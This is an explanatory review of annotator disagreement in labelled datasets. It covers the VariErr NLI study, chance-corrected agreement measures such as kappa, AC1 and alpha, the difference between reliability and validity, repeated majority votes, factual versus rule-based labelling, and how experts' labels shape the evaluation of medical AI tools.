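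*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used annotators' reasons to separate errors from variation. Four annotators, who were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author, judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs follows from the first ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). They could choose more than one label per pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons.

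The second round began at least a month later (two months, according to Chew and colleagues). The researchers pooled the reasons, removed the names and gave every reason to the same four annotators. Each annotator judged whether each reason made sense for its label, for a total of 7,732 judgments (4 × 1,933). This included their own reasons, which they may not have remembered. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had chosen it approved their own reason for it.

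The method easily catches slips. For one pair of sentences about Jesuits in Asia, an annotator had justified the label "entailment" by writing that the speaker "does not understand". That reason seems to belong to a different pair. All four annotators rejected it, including the one who wrote it.

It can also find error and variation in the same item. In one pair, a man steps across a threshold and "Tommy brought the picture down with terrific force on his head". The second sentence is "Tommy hurt his head bringing the picture down." Three annotators chose entailment. One of them also chose neutral, because "his head" might be another man's, and later approved both answers. The fourth annotator chose contradiction, reasoning that Tommy felt a strong emotion and wasn't hurt, but later rejected that reason, which makes contradiction an error and leaves entailment and neutral as the accepted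 labels.

The annotators approved 89% of their own reasons. The 500 items had 878 distinct labels between them, of which 129 (15%) were errors. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed the reasons that the annotators had rejected, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators were still far from agreeing after withdrawing everything they regarded as a mistake, with an average of 1.5 labels per item remaining. These figures don't measure how common errors or variation are in ordinary datasets, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their items from a collection of sentences on which earlier annotators had already disagreed.

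A label's unpopularity was a poor guide to whether it was an error. Another project had already collected labels from 100 online annotators for each of these items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of those annotators had chosen them, and only 35 of the 100 least-chosen labels were errors. Ranking them instead by approvals from the other three annotators found 47. A majority vote would therefore have removed many labels that their annotators still supported after seeing the alternatives.

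But whether a label counts as an error depends on who judges it. One sentence said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and an annotator thought this contradicted a price of up to $5. That annotator later rejected this reason, although two of the other three annotators accepted it. In another pair, an annotator took "can savor" to imply "will be delighted" and stood by it, while two of the other three disagreed. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report results that keep only reasons approved by at least two of the other three annotators. Agreement then rises to 0.69, but some of the increase is automatic because this rule removes labels that the other annotators reject.

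The savor pair also shows a weakness in relying on authors to judge their own labels. A fourth label was based on the claim that "savor" means to understand. Its author rejected it on the second look, so it counted as an error. If the author had still believed the claim, the label would have counted as legitimate variation, even though the claim is false.

### One truth or four?

Chew and colleagues used the VariErr data to ask whether annotators were all aiming at one truth or each at their own. They write annotator $i$'s personal truth for item $j$ as

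$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the shared interpretation and $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable difference in how this annotator reads this item. If every $\delta_{ij}$ is zero, there is a single truth.

They then fitted a model for each view. In the single-truth model, an annotator errs by departing from the consensus, which is the label whose reasons received the most approvals. The model is

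$$\log\frac{P(\text{departs from consensus})}{1-P(\text{departs from consensus})} = X_j\beta + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. On the right, $X_j\beta$ adds up the effects of the item's features, such as sentence length and ambiguity, while $\rho_i$ and $\sigma_{ijt}$ stand for the annotator and the occasion, as before. In the individual-truth model, an annotator errs only by later rejecting their own reason:

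$$\log\frac{P(\text{rejects own reason})}{1-P(\text{rejects own reason})} = X_j\beta + \rho_i$$

Ambiguity had opposite effects in the two models. Labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus (odds ratio 9.05, 95% interval 7.31 to 11.20), which raises the probability for an otherwise typical item from about 6% to about 35%. But annotators were less likely to reject their own reasons on ambiguous items (odds ratio 0.68, interval 0.50 to 0.92), at roughly 6% compared with 8% on unambiguous ones. Chew and colleagues infer that people disagree with each other about ambiguous items while finding their own answers coherent.

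Both results follow partly from how ambiguity is defined. An item counts as ambiguous if annotators approved reasons for more than one label. Only one of those labels can be the consensus, so at least one annotator must have departed from it. The lower odds of self-rejection have a similar cause. Suppose three annotators choose neutral, one chooses contradiction, and the item counts as unambiguous because only neutral received any approval. The annotator who chose contradiction must have rejected their own reason, because a single approval, even from its author, would have made the item ambiguous. Chew and colleagues describe the measure as a diagnostic derived from the labels themselves and say that it does not show what causes errors.

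For the single-truth model, Chew and colleagues coded each label in two ways, once by whether it matched the consensus and once with an adjustment for whether its reason made sense, and then treated the two codings as repeated trials, or "occasions". The variation between them comes from the researchers' choice of coding, so it can't show how an annotator's answers change from one day to the next.

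A third model offers a better test. It predicts whether annotator $k$, acting as judge, approves a reason that annotator $i$, the labeller, wrote for item $j$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{approves})}{1-P(\text{approves})} = \alpha + u_i^{\text{labeller}} + u_k^{\text{judge}} + u_j^{\text{item}} + u_{ik}^{\text{pair}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the typical approval rate, which is about 90%. The other terms allow for labellers who write better reasons, judges who approve more, items that attract more approval, and pairs of people who understand each other unusually well. The size of each term's variance shows how much that source matters:

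| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Labeller | 0.02 |
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe these data better than a single truth. By their own criterion, the labeller and pair variances should then be far larger than the item variance, but the estimates are 0.02 for labellers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. The data don't fit their profile of a single truth either, because the item variance should then be far larger than all the others, but the judge variance is larger than the item variance.

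The judge variance may reflect only differences in strictness. With a variance of 1.16, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would approve about 76% of typical reasons, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would approve about 97%. Two such judges could understand every sentence the same way and differ only in how good a reason must be for them to approve it. In the Tommy example, one annotator approved all five reasons, including the one for contradiction, and another rejected all five. It is hard to see this as a legitimate disagreement about whose head the picture hit.

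Strictness could also explain a result that seems to favor individual truths. In the individual-truth model, annotators differed greatly in how often they rejected their own labels (variance 1.41), which Chew and colleagues read as a sign of stable personal tendencies. But the labeller and the judge are the same person in that model, so the variance could come from either role. In the third model, which separates the two roles, almost none of the variance comes from the labeller.

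The pair variance is the best evidence for individual truths, since it could mean that some people share a way of reading. But four annotators make only 16 pairs, and in four of those the annotator is judging their own reasons, so some of the 0.23 may come from people recognizing or favoring their own work. Four people are also too few to measure how much judges in general differ. Even if the model's estimates for these four were exact, the true judge variance could be less than half the estimate or more than ten times as large, under the usual assumption that judges follow a bell curve.

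The criterion can also err in the opposite direction. Chew and colleagues treat a large item variance as a sign that everyone shares one truth and finds some items difficult. But if every judge approved both readings of an ambiguous sentence, that item would have an unusually high approval rate, which would also add to the item variance. The sentence would have two defensible labels for everybody and no personal truths. The annotator who accepted both entailment and neutral for Tommy judged this way, and did so again for the sentence about the avenue and the sea. A model that gives each annotator one truth per item cannot represent someone who thinks two labels are right.

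VariErr is therefore good evidence that some items have more than one label that careful people will defend, but weak evidence that each annotator applies a consistent personal standard across items.

### When a stable difference is a bad habit

Suppose two annotators label a pair of sentences as entailment whenever the sentences share most of their words. They will agree with each other, approve each other's reasons and give the same answers months later. Chew and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and a statistical model can't easily rule it out. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model that estimates separate true labels for groups of annotators who consistently differ, while discounting careless answers. If a group consistently makes the same mistake, the model could easily treat its answers as true labels for that group instead of discounting them.

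Asking the same people to label the same items again can at least separate lasting differences from passing ones. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology measured annotators' consistency over time. The results vary. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators rated some of the same images again after five months. Their new ratings correlated with their old ones at 0.79, while different annotators' ratings correlated at 0.67, so some of the differences between people lasted.

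*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports the reverse. When two annotators rated 250 texts for subjectivity a second time, their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own earlier scores (0.58 and 0.42). Much of the original disagreement had been temporary. The first scores may have contained many mistakes, or the annotators may have since picked up the same standard, good or bad.

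An annotator who changes a label isn't always correcting a mistake. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) describes one expert who labelled the same text several times. The expert divided the text in much the same places each time but gave the parts different labels, including where more than one reading was legitimate. An annotator can switch between two sound readings without rejecting either, so a researcher needs to ask whether the annotator now thinks the old label was wrong.

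None of this separates a bad habit from a defensible view, because both can be stable. A better test is to change the item so that the two lead to different answers. "The man bit the dog" uses the same words as "The dog bit the man" but doesn't follow from it. An annotator who relies on shared words will say it does, and will probably be embarrassed when somebody points out the mistake. If they then revise their earlier labels, those labels were errors. The test can also work for a contested insult. An annotator who says "You're being ridiculous" is offensive because it belittles a stranger should give a different answer when close friends are joking. If they don't, the reason they gave was not the real one.

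Annotators can also explain their reasons to people who disagree with them. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 online workers and arranged discussions in groups of up to three, each with at least one dissenter. Some groups discussed whether a product review was sarcastic. Others discussed whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place, a question with a written definition. After two rounds of discussion, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable".

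Some disagreements disappeared when a worker noticed a detail they had missed or looked up the definition. One worker corrected a mistake after rereading, writing that "the whole review is a joke". Another concluded that the answer "depends on how people view sarcasm". When every member of a group attributed the disagreement to subjectivity, the odds of reaching agreement were about a ninth of what they were when nobody did. But the workers named the causes after the discussion, and some may have called a case subjective only because they had failed to agree.

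Agreement after a discussion doesn't prove that the dissenter was wrong. Groups in which one person did most of the writing were more likely to agree than groups in which everyone wrote about the same amount, so some dissenters may have just given in. Schaekermann and colleagues also offered a 50-cent bonus for each case in which the whole group voted for the expert answer, which gave workers a reason to vote alike. A cleaner experiment would pay workers the same whether or not they agreed, then ask each dissenter who changed sides to label some new items alone. Those who had only given in would probably go back to labeling as they did before the discussion, while those who had seen a mistake would not.

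## Why agreement between annotators does not show that labels are right

Few labelling projects have an answer key, so their organisers usually judge label quality by how often annotators agree. Agreement is easy to calculate because it takes only two labels per item. But annotators can agree perfectly on wrong labels, and two annotators who often disagree can each be right most of the time.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

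Agreement is how often annotators give the same item the same label. Reliability is whether repeating the labelling gives the same result. Validity is whether the labels capture the concept the client wants to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows 3 kg too much is reliable, and any two people who read it will agree, but it is not a valid measure of weight.

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) sets out the usual argument for measuring agreement. If annotators who work separately produce similar labels, they have probably understood the instructions in the same way and will go on applying them consistently. Validity requires this consistency, because if annotators contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the categories don't suit the data. But consistency does not ensure validity. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses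 to the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

Annotators can also disagree often and still produce a reliable result. Suppose 100 people label "Typical of you lot" and 60 of them call it toxic. Two people drawn at random from a crowd like this agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But if another 100 people would split about the same way, the 60% figure is reliable.

A client needs to know whether a measure is unreliable or measures the wrong thing. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) notes that an unreliable measure may still rest on a sound idea and need only better execution. A reliable measure of the wrong thing needs a different idea, because hiring more annotators will only measure the wrong thing more precisely.

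### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two annotators, Dee and Eli, label the same 100 comments:

| | Eli: harmless | Eli: toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee: harmless | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Dee: toxic | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose two annotators each label the same 100 comments as toxic or harmless, and they agree on 90% of them. If each had instead picked ten comments at random to call toxic, without reading any, both would have said "harmless" on about 81% of comments (0.9 × 0.9) and "toxic" on about 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would still have agreed on about 82%.

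The psychologist Jacob Cohen published a correction for this in 1960. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators actually reach:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. The low value makes sense here because Dee and Eli agreed on only five of the 15 comments that at least one of them called toxic. If each had called half the comments toxic, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

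Artstein and Poesio give a more extreme example, in which 95% of the sentences in a set of dialogues are statements and 5% are requests for information. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so two annotators who agree on 90% of the sentences do slightly worse than chance.

However, kappa calculates chance agreement as if annotators assigned every label at random in their usual proportions, which real annotators don't do. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, discusses the "kappa paradox", in which kappa is low although observed agreement is high. An alternative, Gwet's AC1, calculates chance agreement for two labels as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average share of items that annotators call toxic. For Dee and Eli, chance agreement falls to 18% and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.88. Agreement on the same 100 pairs of labels therefore looks mediocre when measured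 by kappa but excellent when measured by AC1.

Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures of agreement, many of them mathematically equivalent. The cut-offs for "good" agreement, such as 0.6 or 0.67, are conventions. The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed the best-known scale in 1977 and gave no evidence for it.

### Perfect agreement and wrong labels

No correction for chance agreement reveals mistakes that annotators make for the same reason. Suppose a client wants to remove abusive comments and, to keep the task simple, tells annotators to mark a comment toxic if it contains a word from a list of swear words. Two careful annotators label 100 comments. Ten contain a listed word, and both annotators mark only those ten, so agreement is 100% and kappa is 1.

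But four of the ten are friendly, such as "That was a bloody brilliant save". Six of the other 90 are abusive without any swearing, such as "People like you shouldn't be allowed to have children". Both annotators followed the instructions, but for the client's purpose their labels are wrong on ten of the 100 comments, including half of the twelve abusive ones.

Dee and Eli may have done better than this. They disagreed on ten comments, so if each comment has one correct label, exactly one of them was wrong each time. If they were right wherever they agreed, they made ten mistakes between them, an average of five each. With a kappa of 0.44, they would then be right 95% of the time on average, compared with 90% for the pair with a kappa of 1.

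James warns that oversimplified or biased instructions can produce high agreement, and that tight deadlines can inflate it by pushing annotators towards superficial judgments. Paying annotators for matching each other could also inflate agreement.

Research teams sometimes knowingly accept less valid labels to increase agreement. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as remarks that sexualize a woman. Because people in court interrupt each other, it was hard to decide whether to count an exchange once or several times. The team chose to label longer passages because this would raise agreement. An exchange with three such remarks then counted once instead of three times, although the researcher knew that repetition makes a remark more powerful. This made the labels easier to reproduce but a worse measure of what the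 listeners had heard.

### Annotation as measurement

Harvey and colleagues argue that labelling is a form of measurement and that a team should check it as social scientists check theirs. They describe four steps:

1. Define the concept.
2. Turn the definition into an instrument, which here means instructions, categories and a screen for annotators to use.
3. Apply the instrument to the items.
4. Question the result by asking whether it is reliable and valid.

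Agreement between annotators mainly tests step 3. In the swear-word example, step 3 went perfectly, but step 2 was wrong because a list of words is a poor instrument for finding abuse. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) similarly complain in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that practitioners across machine learning appear to jump from a broad concept straight to an instrument, with little or no explicit definition in between.

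Small technical choices in step 2 can change what the labels measure. Another interviewee had online workers rate how clear websites' terms of service were. Stripping out the web code made the text easier to read but risked losing the bold type, colours and font sizes, which can affect how clear the real page is. Workers who all saw the stripped text could agree on how clear it was and still misjudge the page that customers see.

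For step 4, Harvey and colleagues borrow several kinds of validity from the social sciences. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, had already brought them to computing to deal with concepts that nobody can observe directly. The swear-word labels would fail most of these checks:

| Kind of validity | Question | Check on the swear-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look right? | Read a sample and notice the friendly comments marked toxic |
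| Content | Do the instructions cover the whole concept? | Notice that they leave out abuse without swearing |
| Convergent | Do the labels match other sound measures of the concept? | Compare them with complaints from the people addressed |
| Predictive | Do the labels predict what the concept should predict? | See whether people leave the site after comments marked toxic |
| Discriminant | Do the labels avoid tracking something else? | See whether they mostly pick out groups of friends who swear |

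Eight of the ten interviewees informally read through some of the labels to see whether they looked right, but didn't publish the results. Seven calculated agreement between annotators, and four compared labels with gold labels. Several said that high agreement doesn't mean the labels are correct, but interviewees felt they often needed it for outsiders to accept their data.

Checks of convergent validity are rarer because they need two datasets that define the concept in compatible ways. Harvey and colleagues cite a review of datasets that mark negation in text, which found that a third had no annotation guidelines. For discriminant validity, they cite researchers who could predict which annotator had written an example in widely used language tests. The examples evidently reflected their writers' habits as well as the skill being tested.

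Some interviewees considered labels valid if they could be used to train an accurate model. This check is useful only if it measures accuracy against an outcome that the annotators did not supply, because a model tested on the same kind of labels scores higher when it repeats the annotators' mistakes.

*Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes a check of this kind on the grading of trainee tutors. The trainees wrote what they would say to a pupil who had made a mistake, and also answered multiple-choice questions about the same skill. Human grades for the written answers correlated with the multiple-choice scores at 0.42, and grades from two AI models did so at 0.41 and 0.48. These differences are too small to rank the graders with only 88 trainees, and multiple-choice questions are an imperfect measure of tutoring. But the comparison can at least expose graders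 who agree with each other about something unrelated to the skill.

Harvey and colleagues' evidence shows what can go wrong better than it shows how often. They found 132 publications from 1972 to 2026 by searching four research databases and following up citations. Few of these explained how teams made their decisions, so they added hour-long interviews in November and December 2025. All ten interviewees worked in research and in North America, five had labelled legal material, and seven had worked on five projects or fewer. Harvey and colleagues chose them for their varied experience and say that the interviewees do not represent annotators in general. They also did not test whether teams that follow the four steps produce better labels. These limits do not affect the argument that agreement can't establish validity, because a single case like the swear-word list is enough to prove it.

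### Repeating a majority vote

*Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* (Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker, 2022) ran the same votes twice to test whether the majority is dependable even when individual annotators disagree.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) collected the original votes for *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, a search for wrong labels in ten popular test sets. A program picked out the items whose labels looked most suspicious. Five online workers then saw each item with its existing label and one that the program proposed, and could choose either, both or neither. The existing label passed if at least three of the five chose it alone. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten test sets.

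Wong and colleagues had five new workers judge each suspicious item from nine of the test sets, then compared the new judgments with the old ones. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. They then ran a small pilot with better-qualified workers, using up to 100 items from each set.

| Test set | Same verdict twice | Chance | Alpha | Alpha with better-qualified workers |
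|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20news (online posts) | 76.3% | 74.2% | 0.075 | 0.306 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 64.8% | 62.0% | 0.074 | 0.644 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 59.0% | 55.9% | 0.071 | 0.379 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | 82.5% | 71.7% | 0.384 | 0.457 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 76.7% | 61.9% | 0.387 | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs) | 79.9% | 64.8% | 0.428 | 0.777 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 71.8% | 50.2% | 0.435 | 0.444 |
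| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 86.0% | 70.4% | 0.526 | 0.578 |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 87.2% | 69.3% | 0.582 | 0.756 |

For the three text sets, alpha was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the film reviews, 41% of the verdicts changed when five other people voted. Raw agreement was again misleading on 20news, where the two verdicts matched 76% of the time but were hardly more consistent than chance.

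Voting failed on the text sets because individual workers' answers had almost nothing in common to begin with. When a client averages ratings instead of taking a vote, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ annotators:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

where $r$ is the reliability of one annotator. If $r$ is 0.3, averaging five annotators raises reliability to 0.68. If $r$ is 0, it stays at 0 however many annotators the client hires. Wong and colleagues know of no such formula for majority votes, which is why they had to repeat the experiment.

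The better-qualified workers had each completed at least 100,000 tasks, with clients accepting at least 90% of their work. With these workers, alpha rose in all nine sets and passed 0.6 in four of them, though it barely changed for ImageNet. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the earlier figures compare two studies run at different times, while the pilot compared two panels working under the same conditions. But agreement between individual workers, which doesn't depend on comparing two studies, also rose in every set, including from 0.14 to 0.50 on the film reviews. The better-qualified workers evidently found something in the reviews that the others had missed or ignored, but nobody checked whether their labels were right.

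For *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, Wong and colleagues re-labelled only the suspicious items, and they say that their results do not reflect the reliability of the whole test sets. The abstract refers to "nine highly cited evaluation datasets", which could easily give the impression that a third of famous test sets are random. The repeat was also imperfect. On ImageNet, agreement between individual workers fell from 0.47 in the original study to 0.22, so something about the task or the workers had changed. The finding mainly undermines the original verdicts on the text sets, because a different five people would have reached the opposite verdict on many of the reviews that the first five condemned and many that they cleared.

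### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Repeating the labelling can expose random answers, but it can't show that the client asked the wrong question. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) studies a common shortcut, in which a company enforcing a rule asks annotators only whether certain features are present, then applies the rule to their answers automatically.

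They wrote four rules with three forbidden features each:

- **Dress code:** high skin exposure, text or images on the clothes, or short shorts or skirts
- **School meals:** high sugar content, a lot of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables
- **Dogs in flats:** large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking
- **Forum comments:** negative remarks about personal characteristics such as race or religion, threats, or obscene language

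For each rule, the researchers selected 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty online workers per item answered the factual question, saying whether each of the three features was present without ever seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a worker ticked any feature. Another twenty workers answered the rule question: they read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two procedures should give the same result.

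The share of workers whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the two groups by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and dogs. Zewe's *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations* gives the range as 8% for the dress code to 20% for the dogs. Under all four rules, workers asked the factual question gave answers that amounted to a violation more often on average. The gap was largest for disputed items. Among meals on which at least 20% of the factual group disagreed, the two groups gave significantly different answers 63% of the time.

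Part of the gap could come from combining three answers. If a worker wrongly ticks each absent feature 5% of the time, independently, then 14% of items with none of the three features will get at least one tick and count as violations. But the factual group also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features more often than the rule group did, so combining answers probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In smaller checks, neither the order in which workers judged the rule and the features nor the wording of the question (breaking the rule or complying with it) made a significant difference.

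Another possibility is that the factual group lacked context, since "high skin exposure" means one thing in an office and another at a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore asked further workers the factual question and told them the setting, such as an office or school for the clothes. These workers' answers still differed from the rule group's under all four rules. For meals and dogs, they did not differ significantly on average from the original factual group's answers. Those two cases come close to a repeat of the factual labelling with new people. A client who ran such a repeat would have found the labels stable and learned nothing about the 20-point gap.

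Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone, whereas a factual mistake only results in an inaccurate description. They did not test this explanation.

They then trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them on new items, using the rule group's labels as the standard. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate under all four rules and more likely to report a violation where the rule group saw none. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or throwing away 50% to 95% of the training data. A school that enforced its dress code with such a model would send home students whom people applying the same code would have let through.

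Using the rule group's answers as the standard favours models trained on that group's labels. This makes sense if a school wants a program to judge as people who know the rule would. But someone could object that the rule group was too lenient, and that a plate with a lot of fried food breaks the rule whatever the consequences. A laboratory could settle who was right about sugar content. It is safer to conclude that the two kinds of label measure different things, and that a client should check before using one in place of the other. The gaps might be smaller in ordinary data, because Balagopalan and colleagues picked items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present.

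### When agreement is good evidence

People who defend agreement as a measure of quality can accept all this and still be right that agreement is useful evidence in several situations.

If every item has one correct label, disagreement between annotators proves that some labels are wrong, even without an answer key. When two annotators disagree on 30% of items, at least one of them is wrong on each of those items, so their average error rate is at least 15%. Agreement does not show that labels are right, because two annotators who agree on every item could both be wrong on any share of them.

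Measuring agreement can also help a team find labelling problems. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends examining patterns of disagreement to find ambiguous items, biased annotators and unclear guidelines. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement about whether online texts contained stigma fell to 39% in a round that introduced a new annotator. The newcomer's AC1 with the two returning annotators was only 0.08 and 0.11. These figures were a good reason to investigate, but they don't show who was right. The newcomer may have misunderstood the guidelines, or the other two may have developed the same labelling habits without those habits being in the guidelines.

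A rise in agreement is more convincing evidence of better labels when an outside check improves too. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment in which graders of pupils' short answers either scored each answer separately or chose the better of two. Choosing between two raised alpha from 0.66 to 0.80 and accuracy by 13%. Making a judgment easier can improve both figures, whereas the swear-word list improved agreement by replacing the judgment with a different one.

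A rise in agreement is weaker evidence when it follows a discussion. Thomas and colleagues also report that two experts checked the facts in AI-written and other texts, and their kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after they discussed their disagreements. The final labels may well be better, but only the first figure measures how much the experts agreed when they worked separately.

Agreement is much stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a comment is toxic, they always agree when both are wrong. If both answers are equally common, a label they agree on is right about 94% of the time. If they must instead name one of 100 plant species, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the 99 wrong names, a name they agree on is right more than 99.9% of the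 time. The true figure would be lower, because botanists tend to confuse species that look alike. But two people who separately copy the same twelve-digit serial number from a blurred photograph have almost certainly read it correctly.

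## Whose judgement counts: experts, social groups and majority votes

When annotators disagree and nobody can check the answer, the client has to decide whose label to record. Clients usually hire experts for questions that need special knowledge, and take a majority vote of ordinary annotators for other questions. Either way, the dataset records only some people's judgements as the ground truth.

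### Experts who disagree

Reading a medical scan takes years of training, so a client who needs labelled scans has to rely on specialists, who often disagree. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) lists three medical tasks on which experts reached a kappa of only 0.23 to 0.29, including the grading of ovarian cancer slides (0.25). Kappa can be low because one category is rare, as with Dee and Eli's comments, so these figures don't show how often the experts were wrong. They do suggest that a client who hired different specialists would have got a noticeably different dataset.

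Högberg and colleagues describe two common ideas of the expert: an oracle who always knows the answer, and a sensor that records only what is there. They reject both because experts' readings vary. The criticism is fair, but disagreement among experts doesn't show that a question has no answer. If two radiologists disagree about whether a lump is cancer, a biopsy can usually show which was right. But there may be no better test than their judgement for exactly where a brain tumour ends, and their answers can depend on which outlining method each of them learned.

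### Five tools in one hospital

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how a large US hospital decided whether to adopt AI tools for reading scans. Over 11 months in 2019, the researchers sat in on 31 meetings and interviewed the radiologists in charge. Five tools reached a trial. Their developers had reported high scores, mostly as an AUC. An AUC of 0.93 means that the tool ranks a random scan labelled malignant above a random scan labelled benign 93% of the time. The score therefore depends on the labels, and the hospital had to supply its own labels for the trial.

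| Tool | Reported score | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Urgent cases among chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97, by disease | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91, by region (a similar score) | One of four experts, revised by a specialist | One senior specialist |
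| Breast cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's judgement |
| Breast cancer on ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a diagnosis after one year | Mostly one radiologist's judgement |

All five tools disappointed the radiologists. The brain tool's outlines were obviously wrong, since they included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. But when the team displayed their own expert's outline, it had patchy areas in the tumour's core. The radiologists then described very different ways they would have drawn it. One said the outline met their standard protocol, and that the protocol might be the problem.

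Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment by distinguishing an expert's conclusions ("know-what") from the skills and habits that lead to them ("know-how"). The label "malignant" records a conclusion. To reach it, a radiologist normally compares the scan with the patient's earlier ones, considers the patient's history and may order another kind of scan. The ultrasound tool was given only two cropped images. In the mammogram study, the radiologists saw only the current image because the developers wanted a fair comparison with the tool, although ignoring earlier images in ordinary practice would count as malpractice.

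Context that the tool lacks, such as a patient's earlier scans, can cause problems whether or not the labeller has it. A labeller who sees the scans may give the right label, but the tool then has to reach the same conclusion from less evidence. Withholding the scans from the labeller makes the comparison fairer, but the label is then worse than the same doctor's ordinary diagnosis.

However, the labels for the two breast tools don't fit this explanation well. Their developers had mostly used biopsies or later diagnoses, while the hospital mostly used one radiologist's opinion. When tool and radiologist disagreed, the tool may well have been right. One manager said that the mammogram tool was wrong in many cases and the radiologist in many others. The trial is therefore poor evidence against the developers' labels. Hiding the earlier images casts more doubt on the claim that the tool had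 beaten radiologists by 0.11, since those radiologists had to work without them.

Biopsies also leave some patients unchecked, because doctors take them only from patients who already look suspicious. Radiologists miss up to 12% of US breast cancers at the first mammogram, and another manager pointed out that discovering such a miss takes at least a year.

The hospital went ahead with three tools without settling how accurate they were. The chest tool only changed the order in which doctors read the X-rays, so a false alarm would just move a patient up the queue. The two breast tools stalled because nobody could say what benefit would justify the risk. Most of this evidence comes from managers, so it explains why they lost confidence better than it shows how badly each tool performed.

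### Choosing which experts to trust

Developers who can't check experts' labels sometimes rank the experts instead. Högberg (2025), in *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, interviewed 15 researchers working on medical AI in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. One, who was predicting breast cancer, cited studies in which, in extreme cases, one hospital was four times as accurate as another, so their team preferred labels from university hospitals. Another interviewee trusted pathologists over radiologists on the same cases.

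Choosing the best hospital improves the labels but can make the data less like the cases the system will be used on. A university hospital may have newer scanners and sicker patients than a small-town clinic. One interviewee, whose tumour images all came from a single hospital, worried that her program would recognise disease only in images from one manufacturer's equipment.

The breast cancer team could also rely less on opinion, because it gave more weight to whether a patient had cancer five years after the scan than to the radiologist's original opinion. Most developers can't do this. One of Högberg's interviewees had recruited neurologists to paint the regions of the brain onto scans, which could take a full working day per brain, so getting five independent opinions on each brain could take five days of work.

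Another interviewee argued that as long as the doctor's answer is the ground truth, the machine can't be better than the doctor. This underestimates training, because a program that learns from many doctors' labels can average out some of their independent mistakes. But a test set labelled by one doctor would hide the improvement.

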